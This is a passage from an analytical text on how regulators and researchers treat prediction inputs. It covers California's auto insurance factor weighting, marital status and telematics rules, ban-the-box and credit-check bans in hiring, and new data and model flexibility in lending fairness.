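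### Raising and lowering a factor to comply

Once an insurer has the weights, they must come out in the legal order, with each optional factor below driving experience. If they don't, the insurer has to change the relativities:

new relativity = (initial relativity − average) × correction factor + average

A correction factor above 1 spreads out a rating factor's relativities, which Hunstad calls pumping, and one below 1 draws them together, which he calls tempering. The rating factor's weight rises or falls in proportion to the correction factor.

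Suppose the insurer above has a weight of $130 for safety record, $80 for mileage and $72 for experience. It also rates cars by claims frequency in their area, with a relativity of 0.70 for half of them and 1.30 for the other half. That factor has a weight of $120, which is too high. The insurer has two main ways to fix this:

- **Temper the area factor.** A correction factor just under 0.6 brings the relativities to about 0.82 and 1.18. Drivers in the cheaper areas then pay 17% more than their claims justify, and those in the dearer areas pay 9% less.
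- **Pump mileage and experience.** Mileage needs a correction factor just over 1.5, which moves its lowest relativity from 0.50 to 0.25 and its highest from 1.60 to 1.90. People who drive very little would pay a quarter of the average price, though they cost half the average.

Either way, the insurer deliberately makes its prices less accurate. The regulations limit this loss of accuracy somewhat. A corrected weight may exceed the next one in the order by no more than 0.25, so an insurer can't pump a factor much further than it needs to.

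Some actuaries objected that such changes make rates excessive for some customers and inadequate for others, which is what insurance law usually means by unfair discrimination. Hunstad answers that actuarial principles already allow for statutes that override loss costs, and points out that the same critics did not object when insurers changed relativities for marketing purposes. His point about consistency is fair, but it doesn't make the prices more accurate.

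When California drafted weighting rules in 1993, Allstate estimated that 54% of its good drivers would pay more and 63% of its other drivers would pay less, even though the law behind the rules was meant to reward safe driving. The Los Angeles Times reported the estimate in *Insurance Rules Would Hike Cost for Most Drivers*.

Hunstad later simulated how compliance would change six-month premiums for bodily injury cover for about nine million customers of nine insurers. None complied at the start. Most already gave the safety record the most weight, but mileage often ranked below several optional factors. Every insurer had to at least double the influence of mileage, and one had to increase it more than tenfold. Even so, close to 60% of customers ended up within $30 of their old premium, and about 4% paid at least $100 more. Average premiums for good drivers changed by about $1.

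The choice of formula affected some groups more than the market as a whole. With standardised factors, drivers in their first two years would pay $94 more on average under Single Omit, but only $2 more under Average Class. Drivers with the lowest mileage would save $17 under Single Omit and $41 under Average Class. Voters had asked for an order of importance, and the choice of how to measure it, which seemed technical, affected which drivers would pay more.

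The simulation can't measure how much the rules reduce accuracy. Most insurers couldn't link their claims to their rating categories, so Hunstad had to assume that their existing relativities reflected the cost of claims. He measured how far premiums moved from the old prices, which may not have been accurate.

### Territory after 2006

The 1996 rules compared the weight of driving experience with the average weight of the optional factors, so an insurer could offset one heavy factor with many light ones. If an insurer had nine optional factors weighing $10 each and a territory factor weighing $120, the average would be $21. The insurer could then comply with an experience weight just above $21, even though territory would affect premiums far more.

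In 2006 the commissioner, John Garamendi, replaced the average with the present rule, under which each optional factor must weigh less than driving experience. Insurance Journal reported that the draft gave insurers two years to comply fully but required significant progress in the first. Garamendi said that the delay and the insurers' high profits would prevent much harm to policyholders wherever they lived.

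Location can still outweigh experience under this rule because it counts as two factors, one for claims frequency and one for severity. In the example, an insurer could use relativities of 0.82 and 1.18 for each. A driver in an area that was bad on both would pay 1.39 times the average, and a driver in an area good on both would pay 0.67 times the average. Hunstad had found that splitting territory this way reduced the changes insurers needed to make to their other factors. The split made compliance easier but weakened the limit.

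The limit probably still reduces racial gaps somewhat. ProPublica found such gaps at a much smaller share of companies in California than in Illinois, though it used different definitions for the two states, and the states themselves differ.

### The argument over marital status

The list changes when the commissioner changes his mind or voters elect a new one. In 1994 Garamendi banned marital status, age and sex as rating factors because drivers could not control them. His successor, Chuck Quackenbush, restored marital status in 1996, and the commissioner who removed sex in 2018 kept marital status on the list. *Group Insurance Plans Under Insurance Code Section 1861.12*, a December 2019 draft from the California Department of Insurance, would have added group membership to the optional factors.

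In 2022 Adamma Ison and other unmarried drivers asked a court to make the insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, remove marital status from the list. They alleged that they paid about $56 to $100 more than married drivers because of it. Consumer Watchdog, whose founder wrote Proposition 103, cites an April 2025 test in which GEICO quoted a single 50-year-old with a clean record $331.40 for six months' cover, and a married one $250.40.

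Proposition 103 makes insurers obey the state's civil rights laws. The main one, the Unruh Act, did not mention marital status until the legislature added it in 2005. On 16 July 2026 the California Court of Appeal ruled against Ison by two votes to one. The majority relied on a clause under which the Unruh Act gives nobody a right that is "conditioned or limited by law". They reasoned that a regulation is a kind of law, and that this one took precedence over the general statute because it specifically allowed insurers to treat married and unmarried drivers differently.

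Justice Tucher, dissenting, argued that voters had bound insurers to the civil rights laws, including later changes to them, so a commissioner could not keep approving what those laws had come to forbid. She also rejected accurate statistics as a defence. California's supreme court had already held that a nightclub's discounts for women were unlawful, even though its weekly Ladies' Night brought in more money than any other night.

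The case, like the Washington litigation over credit scores, was about which body of law controls the list. Neither side disputed that marital status predicts claims. This time the regulator won, because the court upheld a specific regulation despite a general statute against discrimination.

Lara had defended the regulation in court and won. Two months later, on 16 September, he proposed repealing it. "The price of your auto insurance should be based on how you drive", he said in a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026). He added that personal circumstances had nothing to do with how people drive.

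InsuranceNewsNet's *Could marital status be the next insurance rating factor to fall?* reports that insurers defend the factor. They have the stronger argument on whether it predicts losses. An insurer must support the relativities in its plan with claims data before the department approves it, so marital status could hardly have stayed in use for 30 years if it were unrelated to claims. But Lara doesn't need to show that it is useless, because the commissioner "may" adopt factors that predict losses and Proposition 103 doesn't require him to adopt all of them.

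Racial disparity is a stronger argument for removing marital status. The Consumer Federation of America, quoted by Consumer Watchdog, found that 70% of Black drivers pay the surcharge for being unmarried, compared with fewer than half of white drivers. That is a disparate impact, but it mostly reflects differences in marriage rates and doesn't show that the surcharge exceeds the difference in claims between married and unmarried drivers.

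Removing a factor such as marital status affects the other factors less under sequential analysis than it would elsewhere. Insurers estimate the three mandatory factors before they look at marital status, so removing it does not change those estimates. Only optional factors that come later in the analysis could absorb some of its effect. As of 13 November 2026, the California Department of Insurance's *2026 Press Releases* listed the proposal but no final adoption.

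### What telematics measures

An approved list keeps out new predictors as well as old ones. In car insurance, the most valuable new one is probably telematics, or data on how a car is driven. This data can cover distance, time of day, speed, braking, acceleration and cornering, and a phone can also record whether someone is handling it while the car is moving. Californian insurers may use a device to verify mileage, which is already a mandatory factor, but they can't base prices on how people brake.

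Excluding data on braking and speed seems strange in a system that is supposed to put driving first. A safety record consists of accidents and traffic violations, which are rare, so most drivers, including many bad ones, have a clean record in any given year. Braking and speed provide evidence about a driver on every trip.

Research outside California suggests that driving data predict claims. Verbelen, Antonio and Claeskens (2018), in *Unravelling the Predictive Power of Telematics Data in Car Insurance Pricing*, studied young Belgian drivers with a device in their cars. Adding the telematics data improved predictions of how often they would claim and made sex redundant as an input. That fits the old argument that sex was a rough substitute for how much, and how, people drive. A new input can therefore remove the reason for using a protected characteristic, but a short approved list would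 prevent this by excluding the new input.

Telematics can also change how people drive. Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2019) followed customers who joined an American insurer's programme and found that their hard braking fell by about a fifth over six months, though they drove just as far. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied another insurer, whose new customers could agree to be monitored for a limited period. Those who agreed became about 30% safer drivers while the monitoring lasted.

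This is a better argument for discovery than the one for photographs of houses, which don't prevent accidents. If monitoring makes people drive more carefully, everyone on the road benefits. But the estimates come from volunteers, who may respond more than people who would rather not take part. It is also uncertain how long the improvement lasts after the device is removed.

### Night driving and busy streets

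Telematics measures behaviour, but some of that behaviour depends on circumstances. Driving at 2 a.m. is dangerous, partly because of tired and drunk drivers. A nurse or warehouse worker on a night shift has little choice about it, so a surcharge for night driving is partly a surcharge on certain jobs, which may be more common in some racial groups or among people on low incomes. Night driving still causes accidents for those workers, so a regulator couldn't honestly exclude it as only a proxy and would have to argue that they shouldn't bear the cost.

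How often a person brakes hard depends partly on where they drive. Of two equally careful drivers, one in a small town may brake hard twice in every hundred miles, while one in a dense city brakes hard six times because of pedestrians, delivery vans and short traffic lights. A score based on braking will rate the city driver as worse. Some of that difference is legitimate, because busy streets produce more collisions. But the insurer is already allowed to charge for the area, within limits, so using the braking score would indirectly charge for it again. If the city neighbourhoods are mostly Black, the score will also have a disparate impact.

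An insurer could correct for this by comparing each driver with others on the same roads, but it would need a precise record of everywhere they drove. This makes it hard to address two common objections to telematics at once, that it is intrusive and that its scores are unfair. Leaving out location makes the system less intrusive, but the score is then more likely to reflect where someone drives rather than how well.

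### Data that drivers did not know they were sharing

In January 2025 the FTC accused General Motors and its subsidiary OnStar of collecting drivers' precise locations, as often as every three seconds, along with records of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. The FTC alleged that the companies sold this data to consumer reporting agencies without properly obtaining consent, and that insurers used the resulting reports to set prices or refuse coverage. A settlement that became final a year later bars General Motors from giving such data to those agencies for five years.

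The same month, Texas sued Allstate and its data company Arity. The state alleged that they had paid the developers of ordinary phone apps to include tracking software, and had built a database on more than 45 million Americans. This kind of phone data can also be wrong about who was driving, so a passenger in a taxi that brakes sharply may look like a dangerous driver.

In both cases, people didn't know they were being scored, so they had no chance to lower their price by driving more carefully. Secret monitoring therefore gives insurers the predictive value of telematics without its main public benefit, which is encouraging safer driving. California's list removes much of the incentive for secret monitoring in the state, because insurers have less reason to buy data they may not use to set prices. The list can't stop carmakers from collecting the data or selling it for other uses.

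### Assembly Bill 311

In 2026 Tina McKinnor, a member of the California State Assembly, proposed Assembly Bill 311, the Consumer Driving Data Protection Act, which would allow insurers to set rates with telematics for drivers who choose to take part. Enrico (2026) reports in *California debate si las aseguradoras podrán rastrear tu manejo* that insurers would use data on speed, braking and distraction to adjust six-month policies, and that the proposal followed premium increases of more than 30% since 2022.

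The bill includes protections that were missing in the General Motors case. According to Insurance Journal's *California Bill to Let Insurers to Use Driver Telematics Mulled by Legislature* (2026), it sets consent and privacy requirements and forbids insurers from using the data for anything except rating car insurance. Insurers would have to describe their telematics programmes in their rate applications, and the commissioner would have to approve any discount for participating.

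McKinnor argues that the bill would make streets safer by rewarding better driving. The state's insurance department and consumer and privacy advocates oppose it, according to CalMatters' *Proposal would allow drivers to trade personal data* (2026). They worry about privacy, transparency and bias in pricing.

Making the programme voluntary addresses less of this than it seems to, because drivers who decline may pay more. Suppose half of an insurer's customers each cost it 400 a year in claims, the other half cost 600, and everyone pays 500. If the careful half agree to monitoring and get a price of 400, the insurer has to charge the others 600 to cover their claims. A careful driver who refuses monitoring to protect her privacy will then pay 600 too. Declining costs her 200 a year, which is harder to afford for people with little money. Monitoring could soften this by reducing the total number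 of accidents, as the studies suggest it might.

The bill would have insurers use telematics to establish the driving record, the first mandatory factor in California's order, instead of adding it as an optional factor at the end. That makes sense if the data measure only how safely somebody drives. But insurers analyse the first factor before any other, so its estimated effect includes the effects of anything correlated with it, and the regulations require it to have the most weight. If a braking score partly measures how dense the streets are, the effect of location would move from the end of the sequence to the beginning, where no limit on territory applies. A legislature that wanted the benefits of telematics could avoid some of this by requiring insurers to remove the effect of location from the score before using it.

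On 9 July 2026 the bill was before the state senate's committee on privacy, digital technologies and consumer protection. It had until 31 August, the end of the legislature's two-year session, to pass both houses. Because it would amend Proposition 103, it needed a two-thirds majority in each.

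## Employers forbidden to see criminal records or credit reports

When an insurer can no longer use a rating factor, researchers can often read its new formula in a public filing. Employers don't make such filings, and a manager usually decides which applicants to call. But many American states and cities have limited what employers may ask, and economists have used these limits, along with fictitious applications, to study how employers treat similar applicants with and without a particular input.

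"Ban the box" laws, named for the box on a job application that asks about criminal convictions, delay the question but don't permanently forbid it. In New Jersey an employer may check records after the first interview, and in New York City only after making a conditional offer. According to *Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024), 37 states and 150 cities and counties had such a law by 2021, but only 15 of the states applied theirs to private employers. A similar federal rule has covered federal agencies and contractors since 2021.

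Supporters of these laws hoped employers would find it harder to reject someone over an old conviction after meeting them. They also expected the laws to help Black men, who are more likely to have records.

### Fictitious applicants in New Jersey and New York City

Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested these hopes with about 15,000 online applications sent before and after the two laws took effect in 2015. The applicants were fictitious men of about 21 or 22 seeking entry-level jobs, mostly in chain restaurants and shops. They aimed to send each store applications from one Black and one white applicant before the law took effect, and from another such pair afterward.

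An earlier draft, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), explains the design in detail. Agan and Starr indicated race only through the applicants' names. They chose common names from New Jersey birth records, in which 97% of people with a first and last name from their "Black" list were Black. They randomly gave half the applicants a conviction for a minor drug or property felony. They also varied whether the applicant had a one-year gap between jobs, and whether he had a high school diploma or a GED, a certificate that people who leave school early can earn by exam.

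About 37% of the applications in the first round asked about convictions. The table gives callback rates from Agan's *Criminal Records as a Barrier to Employment* (2018) for the employers that asked and later stopped asking. A callback is a voicemail or email asking the applicant to get in touch or come for an interview.

| Applicant | Before the law, with a conviction | Before the law, no conviction | After the law |
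|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.0% | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| White | 8.7% | 14.1% | 14.8% |

After the law, employers could no longer tell who had a conviction, so there is only one figure for each race. White applicants went from getting 7% more callbacks than Black applicants to getting 43% more. White men with convictions gained the most, and Black men without convictions got fewer callbacks than before.

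The season or the job market could also have changed callbacks, so Agan and Starr compared these employers with others that had never asked about convictions. The racial gap did not grow among those other employers. By this comparison, the law widened the gap by about four percentage points. That is a large change when only about 12% of all applications got a callback, though most versions of the estimate are only narrowly statistically significant.

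### Falling back on the group average

Economists call it statistical discrimination when an employer that can't see something about an applicant guesses it from the average for the applicant's group. Title VII forbids employers to do this by race, even if the average is accurate. The Supreme Court held the same for sex in *Manhart*. But the rule is hard to enforce against a manager who doesn't call an applicant.

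The table allows a rough estimate of how likely employers thought applicants were to have a conviction. Before the law, a visible conviction lowered a Black applicant's callback rate by 5.4 percentage points, from 13.4% to 8.0%. After the law, his callback rate was 3.1 points below the old rate for a clean record, as if employers gave him a 57% chance of having a conviction. They treated white applicants as if none had a conviction. Callback rates also rose by 1.3 points at employers that had never asked about convictions. Subtracting that rise changes the implied chances to about 81% for Black applicants and 11% for white applicants.

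In a national survey that Agan and Starr used, the real figures for men aged 18 to 25 without a degree were 29.4% and 24.7%, so employers seem to have greatly exaggerated the difference. They also ignored a better predictor of convictions, whether an applicant had a GED or a diploma. By age 25, 43% of the young men with a GED had a conviction, compared with 18% of those with a diploma, yet the GED made almost no difference to callbacks before or after the law.

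Prejudice could explain part of the result. Some employers may reject every Black applicant and everyone with a record, so hiding records from them would help only white men with records. But that can't explain why Black men without records lost callbacks.

A delay has this effect even though the employer will learn the truth before hiring anyone, because statistical discrimination requires only that the missing information take time or money to get. An employer that interviews five people and then rejects two over their records has wasted two interviews, so it has a reason to guess who has a record before choosing whom to interview. If employers could check records instantly and for free at the interview stage, they would have little reason to guess.

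### From callbacks to jobs

Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, measured employment itself, which studies of callbacks to invented applicants cannot do. They used monthly data from the US government's Current Population Survey from 2004 to 2014. They followed men aged 25 to 34 without college degrees and compared places that had adopted a ban-the-box law with places that hadn't yet done so, allowing for local trends and regional shocks. After a law was adopted, employment fell by 3.4 percentage points among Black men and by 2.3 points among Hispanic men, though the estimate for Hispanic men is less certain. It did not change among white men overall. Among Black men aged 35 to 64 without degrees, who are less likely to have a recent conviction, employment rose by 2.8 points. This pattern is what one would expect if employers were avoiding likely offenders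 rather than Black men in general.

The fall was larger when unemployment was high, and it was small and statistically insignificant in the South, where more of the population is Black. Doleac and Hansen suggest that employers can turn away a whole group only when they have plenty of other applicants.

The size of the main estimate is harder to accept, because most of the laws in these years covered only government jobs, which most of these men would never have held. Doleac and Hansen reply that public campaigns also persuaded private companies to drop the box, and that workers move between the two sectors. But if employers were reacting to lost information, laws that also covered private companies should have reduced Black employment much more. Doleac and Hansen found no significant extra effect, though their estimate was imprecise.

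Later work has weakened the finding. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in how the original study had recorded the laws. The result from the Current Population Survey hardly changed, but they found no significant effect in the American Community Survey, which has a far larger sample. The difference between the two surveys' results was too large to attribute to chance, and Burton and Wasser could not fully explain it.

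Kaestner and Wang extended the original survey to 2019. They found that employment among young Black men fell by three to four points up to 2014, much as Doleac and Hansen had found, then rose by about two points, with no significant effect over the whole period. The early fall came mainly from laws that covered only state employees, and it was so large that they suspect it is spurious. A tighter job market after 2014 is another possible explanation. They also point to weak enforcement. In 2016, 21% of businesses in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area still asked about criminal records on their forms.

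Agan and Starr's experiment is better evidence than these surveys of how employers react when they can't see criminal records, because its applicants were designed to be alike. The surveys are better evidence of the total effect on jobs, but they disagree about whether there is one. The experiment and the surveys that found no effect could both be right, since most employers in the experiment had never asked about convictions on their application forms, and a man who gets fewer callbacks may still find work by applying to more places.

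### Do people with records gain?

When employers can't separate two groups, the people whom the input counted against benefit from being mixed with everybody else. In the experiment, callback rates rose by about six percentage points for white men with convictions and about two for Black men with convictions, before subtracting the general rise in callbacks. Agan and Starr combined their draft estimates with real conviction rates and calculated that callback rates would still fall by 1.7 points for Black men as a whole and rise by 1.1 points for white men.

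It is less clear whether the extra callbacks lead to jobs. Jackson and Zhao, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that a Massachusetts reform slightly reduced employment among people with records, probably because it changed how they looked for work rather than how employers chose. A study of Seattle's law found no effect. But Weiss, Dawson and colleagues cite research in which public-sector employment of people with records rose by 4% to 18% (*Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, 2025).

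Weiss and colleagues also studied the University of Texas Medical Branch, using the employer's own files. In September 2014 it voluntarily stopped asking about criminal records before making a conditional offer, and limited the convictions for which it could withdraw one. If the policy had worked, the share of offers going to people with records should have risen, but it didn't. Hiring jumped in the month before the change, which suggests that managers wanted to choose while they could still see the records. Afterwards they may have relied more on traits associated with having a record, such as personality. The study covered only one employer with a well-educated workforce, and it had no comparison group or data on race.

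The National Employment Law Project supports these laws. Its paper *Racial Profiling in Hiring* responds to the two best-known studies, objecting that their argument "blames the reform" instead of the root of the problem. The paper is right that employers are the ones discriminating, but a legislator deciding whether to remove an input still has to predict what employers will do without it. The legislator might reasonably accept some harm to other applicants because people with records need work so badly.

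### Bans on credit checks

Employers also look at credit reports, though a report that predicts insurance claims may not predict job performance. *No More Credit Score* (Clifford and Shoag, 2016) cites industry surveys that found 47% of employers used credit information in hiring. Washington State restricted the practice in 2007, and nine more states had followed by the time Clifford and Shoag wrote. One aim of these laws was to help minority applicants, who have lower credit scores on average.

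Clifford and Shoag found that bans on employer credit checks raised employment in the areas with the lowest credit scores. But employers also began asking for more education and experience in their job advertisements, which is direct evidence that they replaced one input with others. Overall, the bans left Black workers, people under 22, and people with scores somewhat above the bottom relatively worse off.

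In *Deleting a Signal*, Bartik and Nelson (2025) found that bans on employer credit checks lowered the job-finding rate of Black job-seekers by three percentage points. In an earlier version, they also estimated that the bans raised the rate at which Black new hires involuntarily lost their jobs by four percentage points, which suggests that employers were choosing less well.

Their explanation depends on how much employers can learn about each group in other ways, not on which group has the better average credit. They estimate that employers learn less about Black applicants than about white ones from interviews and similar tools, so the credit report mattered more in assessing Black applicants.

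For example, suppose white and Black applicants are equally good on average. An employer estimates each applicant's quality by averaging three sources: the group average, a credit report and an interview. It weights each source by its precision, meaning how little error it contains. The group average and the credit report each have a weight of 1. The interview has a weight of 3 for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants.

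Suppose an applicant is really 3 points better than average. An employer who sees the credit report gives individual evidence four-fifths of the weight if the applicant is white and two-thirds if he is Black, so it will typically rate him at 2.4 or 2.0. Without the report, those ratings fall to 2.25 and 1.5. If the job requires a rating of 1.8, the ban disqualifies only the Black applicant.

The result reverses when an employer rejects only the weakest applicants. A Black applicant 3 points below average would rise from −2.0 to −1.5, and could pass a cut-off of −1.8. Removing an accurate input therefore tends to hurt good applicants and help weak ones from the group the employer understands least.

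Adding an input can therefore also help a group that scores badly on it, if employers had been assuming the group would score even worse. Doleac and Hansen describe research in which Black employment rose by 7% to 30% when employers required drug tests, with the largest gains among low-skilled Black men. When a national company introduced a personality test on which minority applicants tended to score lower, it chose more productive workers and the racial mix of its staff stayed the same.

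### When software does the sorting

In Agan and Starr's experiment, store managers or the local managers above them decided which applicants to call. An employer that uses a model instead can withhold applicants' criminal records, race, names and addresses from it. Agan and Starr suggested hiding names and addresses from human recruiters, but nobody had shown that this would work.

A model that cannot see race or the criminal record still scores each applicant by the average for people who match on its remaining inputs, as insurers' models do. Suppose a known conviction lowers an applicant's score by 5 points. A model that cannot see the record, but has learned the conviction rates in the national survey, would subtract about 2.2 points from everyone with a GED and 0.9 from everyone with a diploma. If it could use race alone, it would subtract only about 1.5 points from a Black applicant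 and 1.2 from a white one.

An accurate model might therefore treat Black men without records better than those managers did, because it wouldn't overestimate the link between race and criminal records or overlook the link between a GED and criminal records. But it would treat people with a GED and no conviction worse, since the managers hadn't penalized them. It could also undo more of the law's benefit for people with records, because each further input, such as a gap between jobs or the type of past employer, could make its guess about the hidden record more accurate. A language model that screens whole applications would have more such clues.

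How much a model infers about a hidden criminal record depends partly on what it is trained to predict. At the Texas hospital system, people with a record were about 12 percentage points less likely to start work after a conditional offer. A model trained to predict who starts work would learn to give lower scores to applicants who resemble them, even without access to criminal records. A model trained to predict job performance would infer the record only to the extent that it is related to performance.

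A model is easier to test than a manager because researchers can submit the same application to it twice on the same day with one input changed. They can also run Huang and Hooker's proxy test on it, with the criminal record in place of a protected characteristic. But that test requires every applicant's criminal record. An employer that follows a law like New York City's learns the records only of people it has offered jobs, so it would need another source of data to find out whether its model infers the other applicants' records.

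## New data in lending decisions

Lenders, like employers, have to judge strangers. But a lender finds out within a few years which of its borrowers repaid, so it can check whether a new input predicts default. Lenders have tried inputs ranging from rent payments to the brand of an applicant's phone.

### American and European rules on inputs

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance or has exercised certain consumer rights. This list comes from a 2003 notice by the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the detailed rules, Regulation B, at the time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes them now. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender may generally consider any other information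 it obtains, so the rules work by listing what is prohibited.

Some of the rules are specific. A lender may ask whether an applicant has a telephone at home, but may not consider whether the applicant's name is in the phone directory. It may not use statistics about who is likely to have children. It may consider immigration status, because that can affect its chances of collecting the debt.

Age has the most unusual rule, since Regulation B lets a model use it more freely than a person can. A lender may use age in a scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", which roughly means that the lender built the system from data on past applicants with accepted statistical methods and keeps checking it. Applicants aged 62 or over must get at least as many points for age as the most favored younger group. So a lender may give a 25-year-old fewer points for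 age than a 45-year-old, but it must give a 70-year-old at least as many as the 45-year-old. A loan officer who assesses applications by hand may consider age only to judge something else, such as how soon an applicant's income will fall at retirement.

A lender that turns someone down must also give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. This duty indirectly limits which inputs a lender can use, because the lender has to know which ones led to each refusal and be willing to name them.

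The European Union's second Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, comes close to setting a list of approved inputs. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. A lender must assess whether a consumer can repay using relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and may collect only what is necessary and proportionate. It may not use data from social networks or the "special categories" of data in EU privacy law, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. If the lender automates the assessment, the consumer can ask for an explanation and a review by a person.

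The ban on special categories is hard to follow because a bank statement may show union dues, a donation to a mosque and payments to a cancer clinic. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data count as a special category even if they reveal such facts only indirectly. A European lender that uses bank statements may therefore have to remove some payments before giving the statements to its model.

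### Beyond the credit file

Most new lending data are meant to help people whose credit files contain little information. Upstart (2021), a company whose models banks use to make personal loans, told regulators that four in five Americans who have borrowed have never defaulted, yet fewer than half have access to prime credit. The company has an obvious interest in this comparison, but Blattner and Nelson (2021) provide independent evidence of the problem. In *How Costly Is Noise?*, they found that credit scores predict default less accurately for minority and low-income Americans, mainly because their files contain less information. They estimated that making scores equally precise across groups would cut the gaps in mortgage approval rates by about half.

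Cash flow is probably the best-supported addition. A bank account shows when wages arrive, how often the balance runs out and whether the customer pays regular bills. In 2019 the nonprofit research group FinRegLab studied data from six companies that already used cash-flow data. Cash-flow measures generally predicted default about as well as traditional credit scores, and the two together predicted it better than either alone. FinRegLab also found that cash flow predicted risk within racial groups, so it wasn't merely a proxy for race. But the study covered only loans the companies had chosen to make, and nobody knows whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

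A lending system can be designed to count rent only in an applicant's favor. In 2021, Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, began looking for rent payments in applicants' bank records. It rewards a good record without penalizing a missing one. Fannie Mae estimated that, in a sample of applicants who hadn't recently owned a home and had failed its automated assessment, 17% would have passed if the assessment had included their rent payments.

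Data that is less obviously financial can also predict default. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied about 250,000 purchases from a German online shop that let customers pay later. They used about ten facts that any website can record, such as device type, email provider and time of day. They measured accuracy by how often a model ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who paid, so guessing would score 50%. The credit bureau's score reached 68.3%, the website data 69.6%, and both together 73.6%.

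That is a large gain from data that cost almost nothing. But the type of phone partly indicates income, and customers can change their email address once they learn that it affects the decision. A European lender would also struggle to describe a phone brand as information about someone's financial circumstances.

Evidence on who gains access to credit comes mostly from the lenders. In 2019 the CFPB published results that Upstart had supplied, in which the company's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at average interest rates 16% lower. Upstart had also built the traditional model for the comparison.

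### A better model with the same inputs

A lender can also change its model but keep the same inputs. In *Predictably Unequal*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied the effects using nearly ten million American mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. They predicted which borrowers would fall seriously behind within three years, first with a standard model (a logistic regression) and then with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Both models used ordinary mortgage data, such as income, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and neither used race.

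The random forest was more accurate, but it was less likely to lower the predicted risk of Black and Hispanic borrowers than that of other borrowers. Fuster and colleagues then simulated a market in which lenders set interest rates from each model. According to FinRegLab's summary of the study, lenders using the random forest would approve more borrowers in every group, but average rates could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

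The new model might have hurt these groups by combining permitted inputs in ways that reveal race, which the researchers call triangulation. But a more flexible model can widen the gap even if race has nothing to do with default. Suppose a lender has 100 customers in each of two groups, and default depends only on a credit rating.

| Rating | Customers in A | Customers in B | True default rate | Straight-line model | Flexible model |
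|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 40 | 12% | 10.5% | 12% |
| Middle | 60 | 40 | 4% | 5.5% | 4% |
| High | 30 | 20 | 2% | 0.5% | 2% |

The straight-line model assumes that each step up in rating lowers risk by the same amount, so it overestimates risk in the middle and underestimates it at both ends. Replacing it with a flexible model lowers predicted risk for 60% of group A but only 40% of group B. The average gap between the groups grows from 2 to 2.6 percentage points, even though the flexible model does not infer who belongs to which group.

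Fuster and colleagues fitted both kinds of model with and without race to tell the two explanations apart. If the random forest was more accurate mainly because it inferred race from other inputs, adding race to the older model should have produced much of the same improvement. It produced little improvement, so they concluded that greater flexibility was the main reason for the wider disparities. The exact share attributed to each explanation depends on whether race or flexibility is added first, and the data cover only approved mortgages from a period of cautious lending after the financial crisis.

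This result is a problem for any rule about inputs. As the researchers wrote in a column for VoxEU, all their models complied with the letter of American law. A regulator with an approved list would probably have approved every input too. Only an outcome test would detect the wider gap, since most of it came from more accurate predictions rather than from proxies. Together with the work on thin credit files, the result also suggests that better data can narrow the gap while a better model of the old data can widen it.

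### How much accuracy Upstart should give up

Upstart considers where its applicants went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that the company charged otherwise similar applicants more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this, but it stopped grouping colleges by their students' admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' average income instead. It also began to treat colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group as a separate set, comparing them only with each other. If graduates of such a college earn 10% more than the average for this set, Upstart treats the college as 10% above the average for all colleges. This adjustment uses a college's racial makeup as an input to reduce a racial effect.

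That December the company, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed a law firm, Relman Colfax, to examine the model. The firm's third report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), found no sign that any single input was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. Some inputs, such as the length of a credit history, did predict whether a borrower was 62 or over, but their link to age didn't seem to be why they predicted default. Upstart limits the problem by capping such inputs. For example, a lender might treat a 30-year-old account like a 10-year-old one. The firm's method couldn't detect proxies that the model formed by combining inputs.

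Relman Colfax divided each group's approval rate by the rate for white applicants and treated a ratio below 0.90 as a gap large enough to matter. Only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. Under the traditional legal test for disparate impact, a lender can defend such a gap by showing that its model serves a legitimate business need. The defense fails if a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model with a smaller gap, would serve that need just as well.

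Relman Colfax searched for alternative models by dropping different combinations of inputs and changing the settings that control how the model learns. It concentrated on two of those models.

| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | At least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
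| Expected profit of lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit figures unrealistically assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right. Model 2 was just as good at identifying borrowers who would default, so its extra error must have come largely from predicting who would repay early. Early repayment also costs investors money.

Relman Colfax and Upstart disagreed about how much extra error was acceptable. Relman Colfax tested the existing model on five separate portions of the data and calculated that its average error could vary by chance by about 10 points either way. It would accept an alternative whose average error fell within that range, which Model 2's did but Model 4's did not. Upstart instead compares the existing model's error with the alternative's on each portion.

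For example, suppose the existing model has errors of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 on the five portions, and the alternative's errors are 5 points higher on each. The existing model's average is 100, give or take about 7, so the alternative passes Relman Colfax's test with an average of 105, even though it did worse on every portion. The errors vary because some portions are harder to predict than others, which affects both models equally.

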